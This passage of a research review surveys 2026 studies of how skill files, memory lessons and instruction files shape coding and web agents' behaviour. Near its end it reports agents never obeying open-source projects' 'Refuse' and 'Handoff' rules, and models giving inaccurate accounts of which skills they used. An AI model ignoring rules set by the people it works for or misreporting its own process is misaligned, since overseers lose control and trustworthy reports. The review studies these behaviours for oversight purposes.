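The same model acts in every row, so apart from chance, the 18-point difference between the last library and the model's own comes from what the libraries contain. GPT-5.6-sol had saved mostly recipes for locating objects. In the failures the researchers inspected, it reused thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in a new scene. Kimi-k3's library had more general routines for gripping. Each figure averages three runs, and elsewhere in the study two identically configured runs of another model differed by 20.9 points. The 4.5-point loss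 with GPT-5.6-sol's own library could therefore be chance. The libraries also contain programs the robot can run, so a better library gives the agent better tools as well as better advice.

### Faults in published skills

Agents have also acted on text that attackers planted in skill files. But even a well-meant skill whose advice is sound for most tasks can do harm.

Dong and colleagues collected such cases from SkillsBench and a benchmark of software tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. To the benchmarks' own skills they added public ones with similar names and descriptions. They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill and passed either with no skill or with a different one. After discarding unclear and duplicate cases, they had 125 failures and assigned each a cause from the logs:

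| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element incorrectly | 46 |
| It left out a required element | 36 |
| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| It used or tested against the wrong software environment | 13 |
| It spent its budget on the skill's procedure and didn't finish | 4 |
| The skill's description misrepresented when it applied | 2 |

Only two of the failures came from a skill that shouldn't have been applied to the task. In the rest, the skill was relevant, but details in it caused the failure. One task required a program with adjustable settings for searching documents and for choosing a language model. The skill's example showed only the search settings, and the agent made only those adjustable, leaving out the model setting the task had explicitly asked for. Checking the skill for errors would not have caught this, because nothing in the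 example was false.

In another case, the task involved openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The agent found that the project's copy was incompatible with its environment, so it installed a newer version elsewhere and tested its work against that. The work failed the check, which used the project's copy. In the comparison run, the agent repaired the project's copy instead.

The term "skill-induced failure" is too strong for many of the 125 cases to which Dong and colleagues apply it. The agent passed without a skill and failed with one in only 38 cases. In the other 87, the comparison run used a different skill, which shows that one skill did worse than another, but the agent might also have failed without any skill. Faults in implementing the task, including omissions and unfinished work, account for 17 of the 38 cases (45%), compared with 69 of the 87 (79%). The rest of the 38 mostly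 involve files in the wrong place or the wrong software environment.

Each case also rests on one failed run and one successful run, so chance may explain some of the differences, although the researchers read the logs to exclude unclear cases. The cases are evidence of how a relevant skill can mislead an agent, but because the researchers searched for failures, their counts don't measure how often skills do harm or how many failures they prevent.

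Dong and colleagues also found 182 efficiency regressions, in which the agent passed but used far more resources than in the comparison run. The length of the skill was the main cause in 46. In 114, the skill led the agent to do extra work, most often testing, rebuilding or rechecking something it had already finished (67 cases). The skills' checklists made optional checks mandatory, and the agents ran them even when the task didn't need them.

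## Do agents use the lessons distilled from their own experience?

Many agents keep a memory of past tasks, made up of recorded trajectories, distilled lessons or both. In the main study of such memories, damaging the trajectories usually lowered success, while damaging the lessons mostly made little difference. Agents do sometimes use the lessons, though. Some agents in the same study made mistakes by following a lesson, and in other experiments, some lessons helped more than the trajectories they came from.

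### What the agents remember

Zhao and colleagues edited the memories of four systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks in all. Each system adds text from memory to the model's prompt without changing the model's weights.

| System | Distilled lessons | Recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | General rules drawn from successes and failures on practice tasks | Successful attempts at similar tasks |
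| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Rules of thumb, partial solutions and code snippets | The three most similar earlier problems, with the agent's answers |
| ReasoningBank | Short strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice | None |
| G-Memory | Insights shared by a team of agents | Curated examples, and trajectories the team recorded as it worked |

ExpeL builds its memory in advance and then leaves it fixed. The other three keep updating theirs as they work.

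The researchers edited trajectories in three ways and lessons in four. In their examples, an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In the original trajectory, the agent has to find out whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first. It searches for each man, then answers "Fleetwood Sheppard". The original lesson is to look up the exact name or title when search results are ambiguous.

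| Text | Edit | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Empty | Only the line "Here are some examples:" |
| Trajectory | Shuffle | The verdict that the answer is correct, then the answer, then the searches |
| Trajectory | Irrelevant | A question about a birthplace, searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes" |
| Lesson | Empty | Only the line introducing past experience |
| Lesson | Corrupt | The same advice with error markers in place of some words |
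| Lesson | Irrelevant | Statements such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Lesson | Filler | Rows of dots, asterisks and dollar signs |

Other arms remove the text together with the line that introduces it.

The names of some of these edits overstate or understate the damage they do. The corrupted lesson is still legible and still includes the instruction to look up the exact name, so an agent that used it fully might do just as well. The irrelevant trajectory is also incoherent, because its searches don't fit its own question, so it could confuse an agent more than a harmless remark about literature would.

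### Damaged trajectories, damaged lessons

Removing, emptying or replacing the trajectories lowered success substantially on most tasks. The same edits to lessons usually changed little. These are some of the success rates that Zhao and colleagues report (HotpotQA is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles):

| System, model and benchmark | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, AlfWorld | Irrelevant curated trajectories | 78.4% | 47.8% |
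| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, AlfWorld | Emptied trajectories from the team's own work | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, AlfWorld | Lessons replaced with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2, AlfWorld | Shuffled trajectories from the team's own work | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6, HotpotQA | Various edits to the lessons | 53% | 47% to 56% |

The AlfWorld tests used 134 household tasks, so the irrelevant trajectories led to about 41 fewer successes and the symbols to one fewer. A loss of 41 is far too large to be chance. The HotpotQA result is less informative because a real loss of five or six points would be hard to tell from noise with 100 questions.

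The pattern also held for six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were no more sensitive to the edits, even though each model had written its own ExpeL lessons and the larger ones should have had better lessons. The exceptions were sets of difficult science and engineering questions, where agents were about equally sensitive to changes in both kinds of text.

ExpeL's trajectories and lessons differ in more than form, so a larger effect from trajectories doesn't establish that agents learn from examples and disregard advice. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) points out that ExpeL picks trajectories that resemble the current task but gives every task all of its lessons. The trajectories may therefore matter more because they fit the task better. They also show which commands the environment accepts. An irrelevant trajectory can also do harm. In the earlier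 ReAct studies, examples from the wrong type of household job brought success close to zero, so a large drop in this arm may combine the loss of a good example with the effect of a bad one.

### A memory with only lessons

Agents might overlook lessons because trajectories appear beside them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, which stores no trajectories. They ran it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service.

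With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or even symbols, barely lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. These edits also had little effect on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons help, but not because of their content. They suggest that the gain may come from the mere presence of a block of text, or from its format.

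If they are right, the introductory line, an instruction to use past experience as a reference, might be raising scores. It could prompt the agent to proceed more carefully even when no experience follows. A developer could then keep the line and delete the lessons. Such an effect would be surprising, though, because placebo skill files almost never raised scores in the studies described earlier.

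Chance could also explain these results. The four groups contain between 106 and 187 tasks, so the standard error of a difference between two arms is roughly 5 to 7 points if the runs are independent. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. All the edited arms are compared with the same arm without lessons. If that arm happened to score low, removal would look harmful and every edit would look harmless. Scores dropped in all four groups when the lessons were removed, which makes this less likely, but that would happen about one time in sixteen even with no true effect.

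### Vague lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why damaging the lessons has so little effect. One is that many lessons are too vague to guide an agent. The advice about ambiguous search results is an example, since most models would probably check the name without it.

The researchers examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types. The table shows each type's share of the failures in each of the four task groups.

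| Model | Distracted from the task | Relied on wrong assumptions | Jumped to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8% to 45.2% | 27.3% to 33.3% | 22.6% to 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.9% to 79.2% | 8.3% to 12.5% | 12.5% to 28.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9% to 86.7% | 0% to 11.4% | 6.7% to 39.1% |

These failures show that lessons can do harm, but they don't fit well with the claim that agents disregard lessons. In one task, the agent had to list a shop's Anker chargers and their prices. Without lessons, it typed "Anker chargers" into the search box, pressed Enter and found them. With lessons, it typed the same words but didn't press Enter. It then looked at the unrelated products on the page, misapplied a stored lesson about handling missing results and reported that there were no Anker chargers.

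Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness as how much an agent's decisions depend on its experience, but they infer it mainly from success rates. An agent that acts differently but gets the same result, like the one that ran the online shop's full test suite, counts as unaffected.

Even the outcomes may have changed more than the averages suggest. Gemini's percentages for the shopping tasks imply that at least 31 tasks failed only with the lessons. Since removing the lessons lowered its overall success on the shopping tasks, at least 32 others must have succeeded only with them, assuming both results come from the same runs. At least 63 of the 187 outcomes, about a third, would then depend on whether the agent had the lessons or on chance, because its answers vary from run to run.

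Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured that variation in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. They ran an agent three times without memory, noted which tasks it usually solved, then ran it a fourth time without memory. It failed 9.7% of those tasks. They also examined 355 failures that occurred when the agent had various kinds of memory, all on tasks it had solved in all three original runs. A judging model traced 184 of these failures (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the other 171. In one of the traced failures, the agent stopped too early because it followed an incorrect ExpeL rule that an AlfWorld task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp.

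Zhao and colleagues' error table has no such comparison with repeated runs, so some of its failures may be unrelated to the lessons. At least one outcome label also looks wrong. A task asks about the refund for an order canceled in 2022, but the run labeled a success gives the total for order 170, which another example in the same appendix dates to May 2023.

Lee and colleagues' results support the idea that vagueness is part of the problem. Their own lessons state what to do and when. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 80.3% with ExpeL's rules and 87.0% with these more specific lessons. On new crafting tasks in a text version of Minecraft, the scores were 56.3%, 51.0% and 73.0%, respectively. The two kinds of lessons also differ in other ways, such as whether the system merges rules from different runs, so specificity may not explain the whole gap.

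### Weak influence inside the model

Another proposed cause is that the model gives the lessons little weight even when they are useful. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used a method based on integrated gradients, which gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each part along the way. A part with a low total had little influence on the output.

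The full calculation needs too much memory for long prompts, so the researchers used an approximation. For each token, they measured how sharply the model's loss (a measure of how unlikely it found the output) would change if the token's internal representation changed slightly. Averaging over the *n* tokens in a section of the prompt gives:

score = (1/*n*) Σ ‖∂*L*/∂*e*ᵢ‖

Here *L* is the loss and *e*ᵢ is the vector that represents token *i*. In Qwen3 models using ExpeL on AlfWorld, lessons had low scores, trajectories had moderate ones, and the record of the current attempt dominated the model's later layers.

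These measurements cover only the prompt just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had led the agent to look in a particular cabinet ten steps earlier, that choice would already be in the record of the current attempt, and the lesson's influence would be attributed to that record. Averaging over a long section can also hide the influence of a single decisive word. And when the researchers emptied the lessons, the empty section's score rose in the model's early layers, so the measure partly reflects a section's position or format. The results are consistent with lessons having little influence, but they can't establish this for a whole task.

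Timing may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, let agents request something from memory mid-task. Across seven models, this generally worked better than supplying memory once at the start or at every step. Withholding memory when agents asked for it lowered success, while supplying it at random points didn't produce similar gains. So memory can matter at particular moments, but this test doesn't show whether corrupted memory would have worked as well.

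### Tasks where memory adds little

The third explanation is that models can already do some tasks from what they learned in training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of two question sets that require combining several facts. The table shows how many answers matched exactly when ExpeL ran on two Qwen3 models.

| Edit | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 32B | MuSiQue, 14B |
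|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 60 | 48 | 37 |
| Trajectories emptied | 65 | 58 | 43 | 42 |
| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 55 | 46 | 42 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 60 | 47 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 59 | 45 | 40 |
| Lessons as filler | 64 | 56 | 45 | 44 |

No edit has a consistent effect, and even the trajectories seem to make no difference. But the model gets 37 of 100 questions right, so it can't do the task reliably on its own, and its memory may lack what it needs for the other 63. The experiment also damages only one kind of text at a time, so the intact kind could be compensating for the damaged one. A condition with neither kind of text would show whether memory helps at all on these questions.

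### When lessons work better than trajectories

Lessons and trajectories usually differ in content, so the fairest comparison presents the same experience in both forms. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Codex and Gemini CLI on command-line tasks and SkillsBench. They turned the same set of five trajectories into either a cleaned-up record of the steps or a SKILL.md file. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill files, 55.9% with the records and 59.1% with no past experience. The skill files' advantage over the records was 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4).

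The gap was much larger in some conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codex passed 59.4% of runs with no experience. With five successful trajectories, it passed 44.5% using the records and 75.5% using the skill file distilled from them. When all five trajectories were failures, these figures fell to 28.4% and 51.6%, so even the skill file was worse than no experience. But on another set of command-line tasks, Gemini did better with the records than with the skill files in five of the six mixtures of successes and failures.

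Jiang and colleagues also tested whether any short guidance would work as well as the skill files. On 26 Terminal-Bench tasks, agents passed 47.7% of runs with a brief plan based only on the task's instructions and 79.2% with the skill files. Unlike a placebo file, the plan doesn't control for length or format, but the result suggests that the distilled content mattered.

The length of the trajectories may explain some of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Their AlfWorld trajectories were successful attempts of at most 20 steps at similar tasks, so an agent could imitate them closely. Records of command-line work can contain long explorations and abandoned attempts. Jiang and colleagues' agents ran out of time in 10.6% of cases with the records, compared with 4.4% with skill files. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) found that full trajectories become less useful as they get longer or as their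 details differ more from the current task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that when coding agents reused experience from another kind of work, general insights helped more than trajectories, because trajectories led agents to copy commands that didn't fit the new task.

The lessons also differ, since ReasoningBank's are a few sentences of strategy, while Jiang and colleagues' skill files contain setup steps, tool sequences and checks. A judging model attributed 65.7% of the skill files' effects to such procedures and only 4.5% to new facts. Most human-written skill files are probably closer to these procedures than to ExpeL's general rules, so Zhao and colleagues' findings about lessons shouldn't be applied to them directly.

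### Shuffled steps

Shuffling the steps of trajectories in G-Memory lowered GPT-5.2's score on AlfWorld by more than 28 points, but it made little difference on ExpeL's multi-step questions. Such a small effect is hard to interpret because a model may still be able to recover the correct order. The shuffled steps in Zhao and colleagues' example keep their original numbers, so a model can read the order from those. Even without numbers, it may be able to work out the order from the steps themselves.

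Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tested this ability on 1,700 recipes with six to eight steps. They scrambled the steps and asked five fairly small models to restore them. The best, Qwen3-8B, put 71% of the steps in exactly the right position. Its Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of steps, was 0.92:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

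A value of 0.92 means about 96% of the pairs were in the right order. A seven-step recipe has 21 pairs, so on average less than one pair would be in the wrong order. Models did worse on longer recipes and on more heavily scrambled ones.

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test, using 6,885 how-to procedures from the website wikiHow. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, restored the exact order of the steps in 63.0% of them. Its success rate fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more, but a score that gives credit for nearly correct orders fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Exact matching also understates how well models order steps, because some steps can be swapped without harm.

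An agent with this ability could depend entirely on the order of a procedure and still be unaffected by shuffling, because it would restore the order as it read the text. An experimenter would see no change and might wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter to the agent. The text often contains clues to the original order. Rule 3 in the shop's skill file begins "Before stopping", so its place is clear wherever it appears. *MCPGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild shuffled workflows, points out another clue, which is that a step must come after any step whose output it uses.

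No published experiment seems to have shuffled the steps of a finished skill file and then run an agent with it, but a few come close. *SkillShapley* (2026) removes individual steps to estimate their value, and *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) paraphrases skills, leaves out steps or makes the advice wrong. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shuffles the evidence from which a model writes a skill. On a customer service benchmark, the resulting skills scored 55.8% with the evidence in its original order, 51.7% with it shuffled and 57.5% with it reversed. This gives little reason to think the original order was best. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* varies how agents are told to combine several skills. Stating the goal of each stage, or which outputs later stages need, led to higher pass rates than stating only the order.

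A shuffle test of a skill file would need steps whose correct order a model can't guess. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses suitable plans. Its prompt lists five steps of a purchase and which steps must precede others, and includes a warning that some may come in an unusual order. In one plan, the agent may sign the service agreement only after setting up a budget code, but it may place the main equipment order before doing either. An agent that followed ordinary business practice would probably place the equipment order later. For a skill file, an experimenter could write an equally unusual sequence, remove the step numbers and other clues to the order, and compare the order of the agent's actions when it uses the original file and when it uses the shuffled one. Comparing only success rates would miss a change in the order of actions whenever both orders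 work.

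## When does behavior depend on particular lines of text?

A single line can determine whether an agent takes a specific action when the agent wouldn't take that action by default. Studies from 2026 that counted such actions often found large effects, even where pass rates barely changed. But agents ignored some of these lines, especially rules against taking an action.

### Rules that contradict the existing code

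Coding agents usually extend code that already exists, and they tend to copy its patterns. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested whether a written rule can override this tendency. They built a small web application for managing projects and tasks, with six endpoints (addresses where other programs can read or change data). They then asked agents to add an endpoint that returns a single task. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-6-sol in Codex, and there were two settings:

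- In the ID setting, all six existing endpoints return a task's ID as a number (`"id": 1`), and the researchers wanted the new one to return it as text (`"id": "1"`).
- In the layout setting, the existing endpoints return the fields of a task directly, and the researchers wanted the new one to put them inside an outer field called `data`.

The hidden tests accepted both forms. Agents received no guidance, a written rule, a code example, or both. In the ID setting, the rule was to use text, with a note that this instruction took precedence over the existing format. The example was only a code snippet in the desired form. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed the tests and used that form.

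| Setting and model | No guidance | Rule | Example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| ID, GPT-6-sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Layout, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Layout, GPT-6-sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total (of 60) | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

The rule changed the agents' choice almost every time. But 238 of the 240 runs passed the hidden tests, so a comparison of pass rates would have shown almost no effect.

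These results don't establish that rules generally work better than examples. The rule came with a statement of priority and the example didn't, so Sonnet may have treated the example as one more pattern to weigh against the six existing ones. Testing the rule without that statement would show how much the statement contributed. The rule's advantage also appears only in Sonnet, since GPT-6-sol followed the example in all 30 runs.

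In a separate test, the same rules worked in all 60 runs with the rules in the task description and in all 60 with them in the instruction file. The true success rates could still differ by up to about 6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also added the layout rule to the instruction files of four open-source projects, which raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Other experiments in the study suggest why deleting a rule often changes nothing. The researchers gave four agents six choices of this kind. With no existing endpoints to copy, the agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing endpoint used the opposite form, they switched to that form, also in 359 of 360 runs. An agent therefore seldom needs a rule for a convention that the nearby code already follows. For example, the online shop's instruction file requires prices to be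 integers, in cents. If the existing code stores prices that way, new code probably will too, with or without the rule.

The code has to be close to the agent's work, however. Agents adopted a pattern in 347 of 360 runs when three endpoints for tasks used it, but in only 13 of 360 when three endpoints for projects used it. A convention that appears only in another part of the codebase may still need a written rule.

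### Commands and paths missing from the old file

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang and colleagues studied rules that maintainers had added to or deleted from skill files. In one case, the maintainer of a note-taking skill added an instruction to read an index of projects. Sixteen models each answered a request to file a marketing note, five times with the old version of the skill and five times with the new one. None of the 80 answers with the old version included the path to the index, compared with 43 of the 80 with the new version.

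Adding a rule raised compliance by 41 percentage points on average across 300 rules. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points, depending on the model. The gain from adding a rule was 51 to 66 points if the old skill had never mentioned the command or path, but only 8 points if it had. Models already complied 61% of the time when the old skill mentioned it, so there was less room for improvement.

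Wang and colleagues tested on four models whether a rule to use a command has more effect than a mention of it. Compliance was 15 points higher with the rule than with a sentence that only named the command or path. Adding unrelated text of the same length as the whole revision had no detectable effect, so length can't explain the gain.

An answer can just repeat a command from the file, so the researchers also gave 80 tasks to four agents that could run commands and edit files. For three of the agents, people judged the finished work without knowing which version of the skill the agent had used.

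| Model | Took the required action, old skill | Took the required action, new skill | Work judged correct, old skill | Work judged correct, new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 58% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42% | 62% | 39% | 49% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% | Not judged | Not judged |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% | 60% | 65% |

Agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average, and the share of correct work rose by 10 points (95% interval 4 to 17). For Sonnet alone, the gain in correctness is inconclusive (interval −6 to +18). Correctness seems to have improved less than the rate of taking the required action, but the two gains didn't differ significantly on the 36 tasks with an automated check of the result.

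The required commands and files all existed in the repository, so the agents could have found them without the new rule. With an old skill that didn't mention the required command or file by name, they still came across the name in 42% to 50% of runs. But even on tasks where Qwen3.5-27B had seen the name while using the old skill, it took the required action 19 percentage points more often with the new skill. An agent can see that a command exists without knowing that the project expects it to use that command. In the shop's repository, for example, an agent could notice `make migration` in the build file and still write the migration by hand.

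The averages also hide many rules that did nothing. Wang and colleagues classified every combination of rule and model:

- Compliance improved in 58% of combinations.
- The prompt got longer with no detectable change in compliance in 20%.
- Neither compliance nor cost changed in 17%.
- Compliance fell in 5%.

Fifty-five rules made the prompt longer with no detectable gain for at least half of the models. The models did what 27 of these rules required even without the rule, and they ignored the other 28 even when the prompt included them. Deleting a rule from either group would have no detectable effect, but a maintainer might reasonably delete the redundant rules and rewrite the ignored ones.

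The effects would be smaller in daily use because the researchers wrote every request to call for the rule. They estimate that only about 25% of later changes to the relevant files call for it. At that rate, a 23-point gain in how often agents take the required action would shrink to about 6 points. The gain was also only about half as large when agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill.

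### Notes about a discovery

In the memory experiments described earlier, damaging an agent's distilled lessons usually made little difference. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes written lessons that mattered much more. In that study, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each explored a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Their context was cleared every hour, so they kept what they had learned in text files. Almost all the agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new cubes.

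The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files. They then gave the edited and unedited versions an hour to build as many five-cube towers as possible. The average fell from six towers to two, which is all that the island's original 12 cubes allow. The agent's scores on three other goals didn't change significantly. Cloos and colleagues made similar edits to the files of two other agents:

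| Erased from the agent's files | Significant changes |
|---|---|
| Throwing the rock creates cubes | Two towers instead of six |
| Placing cubes doesn't stack them reliably, so throw them (false) | A taller tallest tower |
| Throwing while jumping sends a cube higher | 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a cube onto the island's highest point, but more objects carried there |

Deleting the note on the jumping technique improved one score, apparently because the agent went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. Deleting a true and useful note can therefore help on some tasks.

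Each version made five attempts at each goal. The researchers compared the scores with a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which counts how often a run of one version beats a run of the other. Five runs per version make 25 comparisons, and barring ties, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if at most two of them go against the trend. With so few runs, the test can detect the loss of four towers but could easily miss a modest change on the other goals. The researchers also chose the three agents and the notes to edit, so the results don't show how often a note matters this much.

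The shorter length of the memory file is unlikely to explain the lost towers, because it would probably have affected the other goals too. But an agent could also learn the technique without the note. One agent with no notes put down the rock, noticed an extra cube, worked out the technique and built five towers within the hour. Such discoveries were uncommon, and only 2 of 13 agents without notes built more than two towers in that time. Deleting a note can therefore make a capability rarer without permanently removing it.

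### Reconstructing a skill from an agent's actions

If a skill changes what an agent does, someone who sees only the agent's actions should be able to work out part of the skill's text. Geng and colleagues attempted this with hidden skills in *Agent Skills Matter*. Their system generates 12 test tasks from a short public description of the job. It runs the agent on each task with and without an instruction not to use skills, compares the two logs, and writes a new skill file from the differences that look like reusable habits. The system has no access to the original skill or to information about which answers were correct.

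The reconstructed skills raised success rates by 6.9 points on average, compared with about 9 points for the originals. Skills that a model wrote from the job description alone raised success by 3.3 points, so part of the 6.9-point gain did not require observation.

Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the text they had recovered. They split the original and reconstructed skills into individual instructions and gave full or partial credit for matches. The reconstructions recovered 20.1% of the original instructions. Skills written from the description alone recovered 13.5%, so a model could have guessed much of what was recovered. On the F1 score, which also penalizes instructions that aren't in the original, the reconstructions scored 22.8% and the skills written from the description scored 18.3%.

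A test with three skills for reading arXiv papers provides better evidence that the text affected behavior. All three reconstructions started from the same job description, so that description couldn't have shown which skill was which. Yet each reconstruction resembled its own original more than the other two originals. One had an F1 score of 19.6% against its own original and at most 4.2% against the others. The agent's log must therefore have contained information about which skill the agent had.

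In one example, agents with each of the three skills and one with no skill gave the same answer when asked to identify a paper and explain its main idea. But one ran a Python script that came with its skill, another queried arXiv's data service and read a summary on a second site, a third downloaded the paper's source files, and the agent without a skill searched the web.

Some of the recovered information may come from the names of bundled scripts in the log, which can identify a skill without showing that the agent followed its written instructions. The four-fifths of the instructions that the system missed may still affect behavior on other tasks, because 12 tasks are unlikely to require every line of a skill.

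### What the decisive lines have in common

In the clearest of these cases, the text specifies an observable action that the agent wouldn't normally take, and the researchers count that action or a result that depends directly on it. The private conventions in Sha and colleagues' tests also fit this description, but a line such as "write clean code" doesn't.

This pattern is partly a result of which rules were tested. Wang and colleagues kept only 17% of their candidate rules, mostly those that a text search could check, and this filter removed a disproportionate share of prohibitions and conditional rules. Vaguer lines may also change behavior in ways that are harder to count. *Harness-IF*, a 2026 benchmark, addresses part of the measurement problem by evaluating each applicable rule in a run separately, instead of giving one verdict on the whole task. It covers 256 rules in 60 multi-turn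 coding tasks.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Agents don't always follow a line that has all these features. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested an arbitrary rule that agents must put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they add or change. No agent is likely to do this by default, and a program can check it. Compliance ranged from 64% to 78% for Claude Opus 5 and from 17% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 5, depending on which of four writing styles the researchers used for the rule.

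By contrast, rewording whole skills made little difference in the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Xu and Wu. Those studies measured whether the model solved the problem, which it can often do even if it misses one instruction. Here, missing an instruction counts as a failure. Explicit wording may also partly explain Zhu and colleagues' near-perfect results, and their rule applied to a single new endpoint, whereas the comment rule applies to every function an agent touches.

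Agents also follow only some of the instructions in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against code changes that agents had made in public repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, but most instructions were either always followed or never followed. The study didn't remove any instructions, so some that were always followed may describe what agents would have done anyway.

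Rules that require restraint are the clearest exception. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source communities' rules for AI contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosure or verification, but never followed the two rules that required restraint, "Refuse" and "Handoff".

Many of these failures probably occurred because the agents never read the rules. Without a reminder, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted the policy to them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with the disclosure rule rose from 37% to 77%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 40% to 76%. Compliance with the handoff rule stayed at 0% for all four agents, even with reminders and quotations. Obeying that rule would presumably have meant leaving part of the user's request to someone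 else, so the agents may have put the request ahead of the rule.

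## Can skill use be seen in the agent's trace or its own account?

An ablation needs at least two runs of every task, but people who supervise an agent usually have only one. They can read its trace, the log of its reasoning and actions, and ask it which skills it used. On short logic problems, neither the trace nor the agent's own account showed which answers depended on a skill. Traces of longer tasks are more useful because they show whether the agent ran a particular command or edited a particular file, but they don't show whether it would have done the same without the skill.

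### Asking the agent

In their tests with six versions of a skill, Hu and colleagues also asked the models about their skill use. Each model first committed to an answer. A separate request then listed the skills it had received and told it to sort them into used and unused without reconsidering the answer. The researchers compared this claim with what happened to the answer when they removed the skill, which gives four cases:

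| | The model claims it used the skill | The model doesn't claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the skill changes the answer | Acknowledged use | Silent use |
| Removing the skill leaves the answer the same | Claimed use without effect | No use, no claim |

The earlier problem about whether Alex is loud is an example of silent use. Qwen2.5-14B wrongly answered "false" without a skill. When given the irrelevant skill, Problem Formalization, it correctly answered "true" but then listed that skill as unused.

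Models much more often claimed to have used a skill that had no effect on their answer. The twelve models claimed to have used the correct skill on 97% to 100% of the logic problems, although it changed only 1% to 56% of their answers, depending on the model. In mathematics, six models claimed to have used it on 87% to 100% of the problems, and it changed 7% to 20% of their answers. Asking the models for the answer and the claim about skill use together made little difference.

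The models' accounts may still be true despite these mismatches, because a model can follow a procedure and reach the answer it would have reached anyway. In the online shop example, the agent ran the full test suite because of the skill file but produced the same migration. It could truthfully say it had used the file, and Hu and colleagues' measure would count this as claimed use without effect.

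A skill may also change a model's answers without the model applying its procedure. Qwen2.5-14B never claimed to have used the irrelevant skill, which changed 31% of its answers. But the correct skill changed 29%, so almost any added text may shift this model's answers. The model could therefore have been right not to claim that it used the irrelevant skill.

The claims may partly reflect whether a skill suits the problem. Six of the twelve models claimed to have used the irrelevant skill on fewer than a quarter of the logic problems, though they had claimed to use the correct one on nearly all of them. The other six claimed to have used the irrelevant skill on 68% to 100% of the problems.

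### Four signals that do no better than chance

Hu and colleagues then tested whether anything visible in a single run could identify the answers that depended on the skill. They used 3,600 logic runs and four signals:

- The model claims to have used the skill.
- Its reasoning contains the phrase "forward chain", from the skill's name.
- Its reasoning resembles the skill's text more closely than the median run of the same model does.
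- A second model reads the skill and the reasoning and judges that the skill affected the answer.

Precision is the share of flagged runs in which the skill changed the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers that the signal flagged.

| Signal | Share of runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own claim | .95 | .32 | .90 |
| Mention of the skill | .07 | .37 | .08 |
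| Similarity to the skill's text | .49 | .31 | .45 |
| Another model's judgment | .76 | .31 | .69 |

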